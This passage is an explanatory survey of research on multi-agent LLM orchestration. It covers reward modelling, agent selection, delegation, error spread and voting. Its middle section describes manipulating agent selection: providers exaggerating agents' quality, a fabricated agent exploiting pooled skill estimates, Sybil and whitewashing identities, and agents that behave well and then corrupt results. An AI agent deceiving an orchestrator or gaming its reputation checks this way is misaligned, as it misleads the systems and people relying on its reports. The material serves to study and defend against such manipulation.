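*Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Tsang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of complete runs by training a separate model, OrchRM, to judge orchestration. OrchRM learns from pairs of winners and losers, which are formed from intermediate results of multi-agent runs without human labels. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies the pairwise loss in learning to rank. Once trained, OrchRM can reward an orchestrator during training, or pick the best of several proposals during normal use, without running the agents.

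Tsang and colleagues report that, compared with methods that run the agents, OrchRM gives up to ten times better token efficiency in training and up to 8% higher accuracy when it picks among proposals. These are the best results across mathematics, web questions and multi-step questions, so typical gains are probably smaller. OrchRM's scores reflect the agents that produced its training data. If a provider improves an agent, OrchRM will undervalue it until the builder collects new runs.

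Agents can also provide early feedback. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026; not the BaRe-Mem team) let an agent pause and ask for another tool, more information or a clearer task. The agent includes its progress and supporting evidence with the request, and the orchestrator can change the assignment without starting again.

These requests also become training data. Suppose the extraction agent reports that it can't read a scan because the orchestrator didn't give it a text-recognition tool. A language model checks whether the orchestrator's decision caused the problem and, if so, writes a correction, such as "include text recognition for scanned files". If the problem arose because the user changed the request, the model writes no correction. The same model then makes the decision again with the correction in its prompt, and training moves the orchestrator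 towards that improved decision. Training also uses the final task reward.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B as the orchestrator, starting from a version that had already learned to imitate expert runs. They tested it on GAIA and on GAIA2, where conditions can change during a task.

| Training after imitation | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Agent feedback only | 75.8% | 46.1% |
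| Final reward only | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Both | 77.9% | 49.2% |

Adding agent feedback to the final reward raised the score on GAIA by 1.8 points, or about three of its 165 tasks, and on GAIA2 by 3.1 points. Gains this small could be partly luck.

The ability to pause and ask for changes helped more, even without training. With Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the agents, the system completed 55.5% of GAIA2 tasks, compared with 44.5% for ReAct, a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. Feng and colleagues report that the system also cost 36% less per task than ReAct.

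### When each agent exists for one subtask

Execution records are harder to interpret when the orchestrator creates its own agents, as in Ruan and colleagues' AOrchestra. Each agent is used for only one subtask, and another with exactly the same instruction, context, tools and model may never run. Just five models and ten optional tools allow 5,120 combinations before the orchestrator writes any instructions.

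Past results can still inform the choice when parts of an agent are reused. SkillOrchestra, for example, defines an agent as a model with a set of tools, so an agent's success rates remain useful when its instruction changes. But an agent may also fail because of the context the orchestrator gives it. Ruan and colleagues kept the model, tools and system prompt the same on 50 GAIA tasks and changed only the context that the orchestrator passed on. They report 96% accuracy with selected context, 86% with no context and 84% with all of it. However, their results by difficulty level are more consistent with 92%, 84% and 84%, which would be a lead of four tasks. The test is small, but it shows why a builder should store the instruction and context with each result, as well as the model's name.

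The results for AOrchestra also depend heavily on the baseline. Ruan and colleagues reported that, with Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra scored 80% on GAIA at an average cost of $0.79 per task, while ReAct scored 49% at $0.07. When Feng and colleagues ran both systems with the same model, AOrchestra scored 76.4% and ReAct 69.1%, which reduced the lead from 31 points to 7. On GAIA2, AOrchestra scored 39.8%, below ReAct's 46.9%.

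### Adding agents, explaining choices and collecting data

| System | What a new agent needs | What a person can inspect | Data for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOrchestra | Trial runs and a profile | Skills, success rates and costs | Under 50 tasks per dataset, plus validation |
| HERA | A role description, then new lessons | Lessons and their utility | Several full runs per question |
| E3-Orch | Ranks for ability and cost | Plans and profiles | About 7,000 tasks |
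| OrchRM | New runs to update its scores | One score per option | Pairs from multi-agent runs |
| Proactive Agentic Orchestration | Nothing, if its model and tools are available | Agents' requests and the replies | Expert runs, then new runs |
| AOrchestra, revised instructions | The same | The instructions | 30 runs |
| AOrchestra, trained weights | The same | Each agent's four parts | 2,000 runs |

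E3-Orch is the only one of these systems with a reported experiment that added a new agent to the pool without retraining. The SkillOrchestra tests changed the orchestrator instead. A handbook written with Qwen2.5-3B also worked when four other models served as the orchestrator, and accuracy on three datasets rose by 14.8 to 24.3 points across all five models. A company can therefore keep its handbook when it replaces its orchestrator, whereas weights trained for one model cannot be reused in another.

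Stored text is easier to inspect than a trained model's weights, but it doesn't always explain a choice. If software calculates SkillOrchestra's score, a builder can repeat the calculation and see why C scored higher than A. If a language model reads the handbook or a lesson from HERA's library, it may still choose for some other reason. A trained orchestrator's plan shows what it decided, but the reasons are hard to recover from its billions of weights.

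The difference in data is larger than it appears in the table, because E3-Orch makes up to 18 complete or partial runs per task. It trained for 150 steps with a batch size of 64, which could mean more than 170,000 runs if each batch contained 64 tasks. An accounts department could easily collect the 30 runs that AOrchestra used to revise its instructions, but training like E3-Orch's would require a simulator or a large archive of invoices with known answers.

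### Better choices or better splits

AOrchestra's trained version provides the clearest evidence for better task splitting. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 2,000 runs by a stronger orchestrator, and its accuracy on GAIA rose from 57.0% to 68.5%. The gain came from how the orchestrator divided the task, briefed the agents and assigned tools, and from making 56% more attempts. A better choice of model can't explain it, because every agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash before and after training. The average cost rose from $0.36 to $0.68 per task.

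Splitting tasks into milestones also helped E3-Orch. When Liu and colleagues removed the milestones and had the orchestrator plan the whole task at once, scores fell by 6.0 points in mathematics, 5.8 in household and shopping tasks, and 3.9 in research. Token costs rose by 27% to 85%. They didn't test random or fixed assignment of agents, so it is unknown how much the choice of agent contributed.

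SkillOrchestra's handbook contains advice on what to do next and scores for agents, so it helps the orchestrator decide both what to do and which agent to call. On 100 FRAMES tasks, accuracy was 71.0% without the handbook, 80.4% with only broad skills and 85.0% with the full version, which adds narrow skills. Because narrow skills mainly help to distinguish agents, the gain from adding them is the closest measure of the handbook's effect on agent choice. But a gain of 4.6 points on 100 tasks could easily be chance.

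On some questions, improving HERA's agents mattered more than improving its plans. Removing the experience library typically lowered accuracy by 6% to 15% in relative terms, while removing the agents' rewritten instructions lowered it by up to 30% on questions with several steps.

Better selection has a clearer effect on cost than on accuracy. In another experiment, Ruan and colleagues let AOrchestra choose among several models for its agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, a difference of five tasks, while the average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. Using Gemini 3 Flash for every agent was more accurate, at 80.0%, but cost $0.79.

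## Protecting the choice from misleading claims and records

The methods described so far mostly use the evidence about an agent without checking it. But providers write their agents' descriptions, and they gain when an orchestrator picks those agents. In an open marketplace, a provider may exaggerate what its agent can do, cite an accurate record that has little to do with the subtask, or register the same agent under several names.

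### Claims that nobody has checked

If an orchestrator always calls the agent whose provider claims the highest quality score, a few dishonest providers can get all the work by claiming higher scores than any honest provider, no matter how many good agents are in the pool.

In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated this with ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which made their claims the highest of the ten. Each selection rule chose agents for 100 tasks, and the quality of each result was the agent's true quality plus random noise.

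| Selection rule | Average quality | Tasks given to exaggerating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest claimed quality | 0.55 | 100% |
| Highest true quality | 0.95 | 0% |

Prakash calls the last rule "attested", meaning that someone has verified the scores. But the simulation gave this rule each agent's true quality without testing any way to verify it, so 0.95 is the most that verification could achieve.

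Choosing by claims does worse than choosing at random only if the agent with the highest claim is worse than the pool's average. When Prakash varied the size of the pool, the share of dishonest agents and the amount of exaggeration, this happened in 10 of 36 combinations. Most of those 10 had at least 30% dishonest agents and medium or large exaggeration. With milder exaggeration, choosing by claims could still be better than choosing at random.

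A test with real models is much weaker evidence. The pool held Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a second copy of Haiku that was limited to one or two sentences per answer but claimed the highest quality. On ten reasoning tasks, choosing by claimed quality scored 8.90 out of 10, and choosing at random scored 9.30. Always choosing Sonnet, the best model, also scored 9.30, so even knowing the models' quality perfectly was no better than choosing at random. Sonnet also graded all the answers, including its own.

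As a remedy, Prakash proposes that every quality score carry a label for its origin:

- self-claimed, if it comes from the provider
- runtime-observed, if the calling system measured it on recent calls
- issuer-attested, if a named third party verified it
- externally benchmarked, if an outside service measured it on standard tasks

An orchestrator could then ignore self-claimed scores or give them less weight. The scores would also need to be recent and specific to a skill. Prakash has implemented the labels but not the institutions behind them, such as rules for who may issue an attestation, how to sign it and when it expires. Without such rules, a provider could label its own score "attested". The accounts department can already use runtime-observed scores, because they come from its own execution history.

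### A true record on the wrong skill

Attestation doesn't help when the record is accurate but irrelevant. The pooled estimates described earlier count an agent's runs on related skills towards the skill a subtask needs. Xia and Wang tested how a provider could misuse this pooling.

Xia and Wang added an invented agent to the AppWorld pool. It had a perfect record in the note-taking app, no record in the phone app and no ability to do phone tasks. By their own screening test, skill-conditional estimates should be used here, because the real agents' scores in the two apps had a correlation of 0.86 and choosing by skill gained 0.19 on this pair. With a coupling of 0.1, the orchestrator gave the phone tasks to the invented agent, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. That figure must refer to phone tasks alone, because the agent was perfect at note-taking and its average regret over all seven apps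 could not exceed 6/7, or 0.86.

The pooling formula shows why so weak a coupling was enough. If the newcomer has B perfect runs in the note-taking app and none in the phone app, its estimate for phone tasks is

(0.1 × B × 1) / (0.1 × B) = 1

The coupling and the number of runs appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. A single note-taking run therefore gives the newcomer an estimate of 1, which an honest agent with even one imperfect result on its record can't reach. Returning to a global score would not help, because it uses the same formula with a coupling of 1.

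The newcomer also distorted the screening test. Its perfect average made it look like the best single agent, so the apparent gain from choosing by skill fell from 0.19 to −0.06. A builder who acted on that result would switch to a global score, which would send the newcomer every kind of task.

### Which defences worked

| Defence | Regret | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of related runs | 0.94 | One run is enough |
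| Base the coupling on measured correlation | 0.94 | The two skills really are correlated |
| Cap the borrowed contribution | 0.94 | The full score still gets through |
| Flag suspicious agents | 0.94 | A flag alone doesn't change the choice |
| Borrow only if the agent has run on the target skill | 0 | The newcomer has no such run |

The second defence is the version of pooling that was safest on honest data. The flagging rule caught every such newcomer without a false alarm, but it tested for exactly the profile Xia and Wang had constructed, a perfect record on one skill and none on the other.

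The last defence, a direct-evidence rule, stops only agents with no phone runs. After one failed phone run, the newcomer could again borrow from its note-taking record, though it needed 64 perfect note-taking runs to take over. With two or more failures it never took over, probably because the experiment stopped at 64 note-taking runs. The newcomer's estimate depends only on the ratio of note-taking runs to phone failures, so 128 runs should outweigh two failures just as 64 outweighed one.

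A bigger gap in the direct-evidence rule is that it doesn't protect against a lucky success. An agent that succeeds at one phone task in five has a 20% chance of succeeding on its first, and with a perfect note-taking record its estimate would again be 1. This is the same small-sample problem as agent B's.

The correction that helped with agent B helps here too. Xia and Wang did not try it, so the following calculation is an addition to their analysis. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure on the target skill, the estimate for an agent with B perfect related runs and no direct ones becomes

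(1 + 0.1 × B) / (2 + 0.1 × B)

| Perfect related runs | Estimate without the imaginary runs | Estimate with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.524 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.773 |
| 67 | 1 | 0.885 |

The coupling no longer cancels out, and an agent would need 67 perfect related runs to overtake agent C, whose estimate for invoices is 0.885. Limits on borrowed evidence also work again. Halving the coupling to 0.05 lowers the estimate after 24 runs from 0.773 to 0.688. If the builder caps borrowed evidence at the weight of two direct runs, the estimate never exceeds 0.75, however many related runs the agent has.

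The protection is weakest when honest agents have short records. If the best honest agent has succeeded in both of its runs and has no related experience, its estimate is 0.75, and the newcomer overtakes it with 24 related runs. Pooling is also most useful when records are short, so a builder who relies on it then should keep the direct-evidence rule too.

### DART's reputation score

An orchestrator can also watch for agents that start to fail after it has admitted them. Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, describe a system that scores each agent as

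score = w₁ × match + w₂ × reputation × match − w₃ × workload

The three weights add to 1. Match is how similar the agent's registered capabilities are to those the task requires. The formula multiplies reputation by match, so a good reputation counts for little on an unsuitable task. This gives some protection against irrelevant records, but an agent that overstates its capabilities raises both terms. Workload is the share of the agent's capacity in use. Subtracting it sends some tasks to less busy agents, which also gives them a chance to build a record.

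After each task, DART updates the agent's reputation by blending the old value with a score for the new result, then subtracting penalties for the agent's overall failure rate and recent anomalies. Each task's anomaly score combines failure, poor quality, failed verification, unsuitable capabilities and lateness. If an agent's average anomaly score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65, DART permanently removes it from the pool.

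Reputation itself has only a mild effect on which agent DART calls. DART picks agents at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score). With equal weights and a match of 0.9, an agent with a perfect reputation is about 1.35 times as likely to be called as one with a reputation of zero, so most of the protection has to come from removal.

Kumal and colleagues tested the system with 19 agents on 150 tasks, such as querying databases and using an operating system, and repeated the experiment five times.

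| Version | Success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability match only | 89.07% | 2.14 |
| With reputation | 90.40% | 1.92 |
| With reputation and workload | 90.93% | 3.08 |
| Full system | 93.33% | 2.26 |

The full system did clearly better than matching alone, but reputation added only 1.3 points, or two tasks in 150, which is less than the usual variation between runs. The workload penalty added even less. Removing the payments for good work lowered the full system's success rate by 3.2 points. Payments appear in neither the selection score nor the reputation update, so it is unclear how they had this effect.

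In another simulation, Kumal and colleagues added three agents that behaved well for 29 rounds and then began to corrupt 100%, 70% and 60% of their results. DART removed them after 2, 11 and 20 rounds, respectively, and removed no honest agents. The system's success rate fell from 100% to 87.6% during the attack and recovered to 99.8%.

Lowering the detection threshold to 0.35 sped up detection but wrongly removed 13.2% of honest agents, a serious mistake when removal is permanent. Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test agents that adapt to the threshold by mixing in enough good work to stay below it. Like the other methods that learn from outcomes, DART depends on a reliable check of every result.

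### What strict rules cost honest newcomers

Suppose a new agent has read 500 scanned receipts, 98% of them correctly, but no invoices. With a coupling of 0.1 and the two imaginary runs, pooling gives it an estimate of 0.96 for invoices. The direct-evidence rule gives it 0.50, the same as an agent with no experience. The rule can't distinguish an honest specialist from the newcomer in Xia and Wang's experiment, because their records have the same form.

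Newcomers face a similar disadvantage outside AI systems. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, studied communities whose members can easily take a new name. Cooperation can survive there if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have a reputation. They conclude that some such disadvantage is unavoidable, because a community that treats every newcomer well also rewards members who misbehave and come back under another name. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, call this tactic whitewashing.

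The direct-evidence rule requires only one run on the target skill, but an honest newcomer needs someone to supply that first task. If the accounts department tests new agents on old invoices, as suggested earlier, the specialist can qualify within minutes. Otherwise, the cold-start problem may exclude it permanently.

### When one provider has many identities

Providers can also exploit tests for newcomers, because registering the same agent ten times gets it ten tests. Exploration has the same weakness. Under Thompson sampling, one agent with no record has an 11.5% chance of drawing a higher value than C, but with ten such agents, the chance that at least one does is 68%. A provider can win most of the calls by registering copies, at least until they fail.

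Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that symmetric reputation systems, a large class, can't rule it out. These systems compute scores only from the pattern of ratings and would give the same scores if the participants swapped names. *Incentives in online systems II* (Loiseau, 2016) states the stronger form of the theorem, that no symmetric system can stop participants from improving their rank with false identities, even if each participant may add only one. An attacker can copy the honest participants' whole network of ratings with false identities, and the pattern of ratings alone can't distinguish the copy from the original.

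Asymmetric systems start from a participant the user already trusts. One approach treats trust as a flow through a network and scores each participant by how much trust can reach it from that starting point. False identities can pass trust among themselves but can't create more of it. But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that many false identities can each collect a moderate score, and together these scores may be worth a lot, even though no false identity can score higher than the attacker did.

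The theorem applies mainly to ratings gathered from strangers. An orchestrator that relies on its own execution history has a trusted starting point, since no outsider can add a successful run to it. It is still exposed to whitewashing, in which an agent with a bad record takes a new name to get an empty one. In the invoice example, a new agent starts with an estimate of 0.5. Agent A would gain nothing from a new name, because its estimate is 0.591 even after eight failures, but an agent with an estimate of 0.3 would benefit. Loiseau suggests an entry fee, which makes new names expensive but also charges honest newcomers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends linking every agent to a responsible person and making that link visible. An orchestrator could then limit trials per provider instead of per agent.

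Shared ratings are already unreliable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a public standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, from its launch in January 2026 to mid-May. Anyone can register, and more than 170,000 agents did. On each of the three blockchains studied, at most 15% of agents had a valid registration file and a working service address. The paper's detection method flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated false identities, depending on the blockchain. Without their ratings, 16% to 87% of rated agents had no valid feedback left. The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can open another account, and the median cost of manipulating a reputation was between a quarter of a cent and six cents.

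*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments instead of ratings to make manipulation expensive. To assess an unfamiliar provider, the system looks for another customer that has paid both that provider and one the buyer already pays. The smallest payments linking the buyer to the unfamiliar provider limit how much the connection counts. An attacker posing as both the other customer and the unfamiliar provider can pay itself almost for free, but it still has to spend real money at a provider the buyer already uses.

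Using 66 million payments by AI agents, Ramji and colleagues estimated that manipulating the ratings would cost 20% of the targeted buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% for ratings that only count shared customers. For 23.6% of buyers, the system ranked first the provider they later chose, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by popularity. These figures measure what buyers paid for, but not the quality of the work. A new provider with no customers in the buyer's network gets no rating.

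## Deciding when to delegate and stopping errors from spreading

Even if providers are honest and records are accurate, each call to another agent adds overhead and another chance of a mistake. An orchestrator with its own tools can avoid both by doing the subtask itself, so before ranking agents, a builder should check whether calling any of them helps.

### One agent against several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared a single agent with four ways of arranging several:

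- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- Decentralised: the agents debate with one another.
- Centralised: an orchestrator hands out subtasks, then checks and combines the results.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator does the same, but the agents can also message each other.

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget the same. The average scores below come from their longer preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025).

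| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Best reported arrangement of several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Workbench, office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
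| PlanCraft, planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

The centralised arrangement, which most methods for choosing agents assume, clearly helped only with financial analysis. It made little difference on three benchmarks and did worse on the other two.

The logs contain a possible explanation. In financial analysis, three agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A PlanCraft task, by contrast, might only require looking up a recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. The orchestrator split this among three agents, one of which checked an inventory that all of them could already see.

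Coordination also used up the reasoning budget. The centralised system averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for the single agent, with the same total budget. These results show what several agents add at a fixed budget, and a company that pays for more computation could get more from them.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their results to predict when extra agents help. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

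0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 45%. If a single agent already does better than that, more agents are likely to lower the score.

The exact threshold is uncertain, because the 95% range for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The rule correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each score came from only 20 tasks and luck could easily shift it by ten points. A single agent that scores well by luck is more likely to land above the threshold and is also harder to beat, which would produce some agreement with the rule even if extra agents changed nothing.

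Kim and colleagues also applied a stricter statistical test that accounts for similarities among results on the same benchmark. The single agent's score remained a significant predictor, but this shows only that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for several. The 0.236 term, which represents the falling benefit of extra agents, was no longer significant.

In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. It has exceptions. Debating agents did slightly better than a single agent on Workbench, where the single agent scored well above 45%, and the orchestrator made results worse on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored below 45%. The most useful lesson for a builder is to measure a single agent first. The models in these experiments date from 2025, and newer ones can do more of the same tasks alone, so old results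 that favoured a team need retesting.

### Folding agents back into one

Anthropic now advises many companies to use fewer subagents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes a design in which one main agent sees only short descriptions of its tools and skills (written instructions for particular kinds of work) and loads the full text when needed. In comparisons across several companies, this design "frequently outperformed" both a single long prompt and a team of subagents, often with lower cost and less delay. One customer found it about twice as fast as its multi-agent system, according to the Japanese edition, *エージェントの構築* (2026).

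The evidence is hard to assess, partly because Anthropic doesn't name the customers, as *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a report on the German news site KIberblick, points out. The advice also draws on companies that benefited from the change, so it doesn't show how often the change fails. Many of the problems it describes come from large organisations, where each department builds its own subagent, adds its own rules and tests only its own part, so a small accounts department may have none of them.

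Neubig made a similar case in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, written when GPT-4o was still a current model and based on experience with OpenHands, a toolkit for software agents. In Neubig's example, a team of five specialist agents repairs software, but the agent that verifies the repair can't search for the faulty file because only another agent has the search tool. Teams also lose information when one agent passes on a summary, and their separate prompts and code take more work to maintain. Neubig thought the hardest remaining problem was giving a single agent the right instructions without overloading its prompt. Loading skills on demand is one solution.

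A single agent that replaces several others still has to choose skills from their short descriptions, so it can pick the wrong one when skills overlap, just as an orchestrator can when agents overlap. But a wrong choice does less harm, because the agent keeps what it has already learned about the task and can load another skill.

### Work that still suits several agents

Anthropic recommends subagents when a long context measurably reduces performance, when subtasks can run in parallel and their contexts can be discarded afterward, and when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. It also considers them useful for verification and for separating permissions. Neubig makes exceptions for agents that hold privileged information or act for different people.

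Both therefore favour separate agents where access has to be limited. The accounts department might keep the agent that reads bank details separate from the one that writes to suppliers. An agent run by another organisation has to stay separate in any case, because the department can't copy its instructions or tools.

According to course slides from UT Austin, two subtasks are independent, and so can run in parallel, if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. Two different invoices can be read in parallel, but extracting the items from an invoice and comparing them with an order can't, because the comparison needs the extracted items.

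The amount of independent work also limits how much time a team can save. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, report that language model teams follow classical laws of distributed computing. A well-known law of this kind, Amdahl's law, gives the greatest possible speed-up from n workers:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel. If p is 60% for the invoice job, four agents can finish it at most 1.8 times as fast as one, and adding more agents can't make it more than 2.5 times as fast.

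Teams can also solve harder problems if they have enough computation and a clear way to measure progress. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents without fixed roles share findings in a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, a team matched the success rate of four times as many agents working separately. In another task, four communicating agents compressed an image classifier to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best result from separate agents. Separate agents sometimes did better when computation was limited or progress was hard to measure. This may partly explain why these results conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, whose runs averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens.

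Output can also differ greatly because the assignments differ. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a team of 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects and found 266 security flaws, while separate agents that each searched a fixed area found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the separate agents' areas. Within those areas, both approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

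*MoCo* (2026) found across 25 datasets that most ways of combining models beat no collaboration in 61% of settings on average. A team is therefore worth testing, but it may not help.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents, 7.8 with decentralised ones, 5.1 with the hybrid and 4.4 with a central orchestrator. These figures are estimates, from the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. For failed tasks, they report a much smaller increase of about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Their table of average success rates implies even less, from 0.98 times for decentralised agents to 1.18 times for independent ones.

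Independent agents don't receive each other's output, so one agent's errors can't cause another's. Their errors reach the final answer because nothing removes them first. In an orchestrated system, errors can also spread from one agent to another in several ways.

Errors can spread when context is lost at handovers. If the extraction agent can barely read a smudged price but passes on only the number, the comparison agent has no reason to doubt it. Anthropic studied a similar loss in groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups using the model Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models.

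Agents also accept wrong results as fact. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have noticed contradictions, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

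Finally, agents built on the same model often make the same mistakes. When Anthropic asked 30 such agents to build a game, 18 gave their first version of the code the same name. A shared name is harmless, but in another experiment, agents that had chosen similar projects also ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

These problems become more serious in a chain of subtasks. Suppose a job has five steps, each done by an agent as reliable as C, and one failure ruins the result. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five steps succeed is

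0.885⁵ = 0.54

To raise the whole job's success rate to 90%, each of the five steps would have to succeed 97.9% of the time. Correlated failures help the job as a whole. If all five steps failed on the same difficult invoices and succeeded on the rest, the job would still succeed 88.5% of the time. Correlation does harm when one agent is supposed to catch or replace another's faulty output.

### Checking and retrying

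A check after each step can stop an error before another agent relies on it. Suppose the orchestrator gives an invoice to C, checks the result, and calls B if C was wrong. With the estimates from earlier, independent failures and a perfect check, the chance of a correct result is

0.885 + 0.115 × 0.75 = 0.971

If the check lets through a fifth of wrong results, the orchestrator catches only 80% of C's failures:

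0.885 + 0.115 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.954

With a perfect check, the orchestrator can identify the invoices that both agents misread and send them to a clerk. The weaker check lowers the success rate only from 97% to 95%, but about 2.8% of all invoices now leave this step with wrong figures that nobody has noticed.

A weak check also makes the choice of the first agent more important. With a perfect check, calling B before C gives the same final accuracy but requires more second calls. With the weaker check, calling B first lowers accuracy from 95% to 93%, because B makes more mistakes and the check misses some of them. If C goes first but the weaker check also rejects a tenth of its correct results, accuracy again falls to about 93%, because B sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

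These calculations assume that B is as reliable on the invoices that C misreads as on the others. If those invoices are blurred, B might succeed on only 40% of them. The success rate would then be 93% with the perfect check and 92% with the weaker one. If B failed on every invoice that C misread, calling B wouldn't help, and both rates would be 88.5%.

The checker can also share the agent's mistakes. Other course slides from UT Austin recommend giving the finished work to a model with a fresh context, because a model that reviews its own work still has its earlier reasoning in its context and tends to agree with it. A fresh copy of the same model is no more capable, though, and may still miss the same mistakes.

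If each step of the five-step job had a perfect check and a second agent like B to retry failures, the chance of overall success would rise from 54% to about 86%. With the weaker check, it would rise to about 79%.

### Testing a three-agent vote

An orchestrator can also call several agents at once and take a majority vote. *More Agents, More Reliable?* models the reliability of such a system separately for each type of task:

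system failure = v + (1 − v) × Φ

Here v is the chance that the voting step itself fails, and Φ is the chance that at least two of the three agents fail. The overall failure rate is the average over task types, weighted by how often each occurs in normal use. Extra agents can lower Φ, but the failure rate can't fall below v.

In the experiment, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B read official web pages about chemicals and listed the hazard statements on them. Each model processed nine substances ten times. The assumed mix of future substances was 20% with one hazard statement and 80% with several.

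No model failed on the substances with one statement. On the others, Gemini failed in 7 of 69 runs, Qwen in 30 of 70 and GPT-5-mini in none. If failures are independent, Gemini and Qwen should both fail about 4.3% of the time on these substances, or 3.5% of the time across all tasks. The ranges below reflect the paper's 32 sets of starting assumptions.

| System | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
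| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the separate agents | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from the actual votes | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote protected the system against its weakest agent but was not clearly better than the best agent alone. If the voting step failed 5% of the time, the calculated failure rate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, about the same as Gemini's alone. The paper concludes that more agents make it easier to defend a claim about reliability but do "not automatically" make the system more reliable.

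The vote was wrong once in 90 attempts. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, but Qwen omitted a statement. Builders should therefore test the vote with an agent unavailable as well as under normal conditions.

Nine substances are too few to tell whether the vote or GPT-5-mini is better, but the results do show that retries don't always fix errors. Qwen's 30 failures came from three substances, and it failed all ten times on each, so asking it again would not have helped. Gemini's seven failures all came from one substance.

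A vote among the invoice agents can do harm. If A, B and C fail independently, at least two are right 84.5% of the time, while C alone is right 88.5% of the time. The vote also takes three calls. When the weaker agents, A and B, make the same mistake, they usually outvote C. If they make different mistakes, there is no majority, and the orchestrator can at least send the invoice to a clerk. A vote should be compared with the best available agent, not with the average of the three.

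### Types of failure

When a job fails, the builder needs to know whether the orchestrator chose the wrong agent, split the work badly or missed an error when checking it. Kim and colleagues start from an existing classification called MAST, which divides failures into problems with specifications, misalignment between agents and problems with verification. They then measured four types of error:

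| Type of error | Baseline | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting a fact or premise | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Growing numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Coordination failure | none | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The central orchestrator reduced the first three types but introduced some coordination failures. These rose to 12.4% in the hybrid arrangement. A low rate of coordination failure doesn't mean a system works well, since independent agents had none but also had the lowest average success rate.

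Neither classification has a separate category for choosing the wrong agent. The coordination category groups together conflicts over who does which task, misunderstood messages, and agents working from different versions of the facts. A builder could label every failure this way and still not know whether a different agent would have succeeded.

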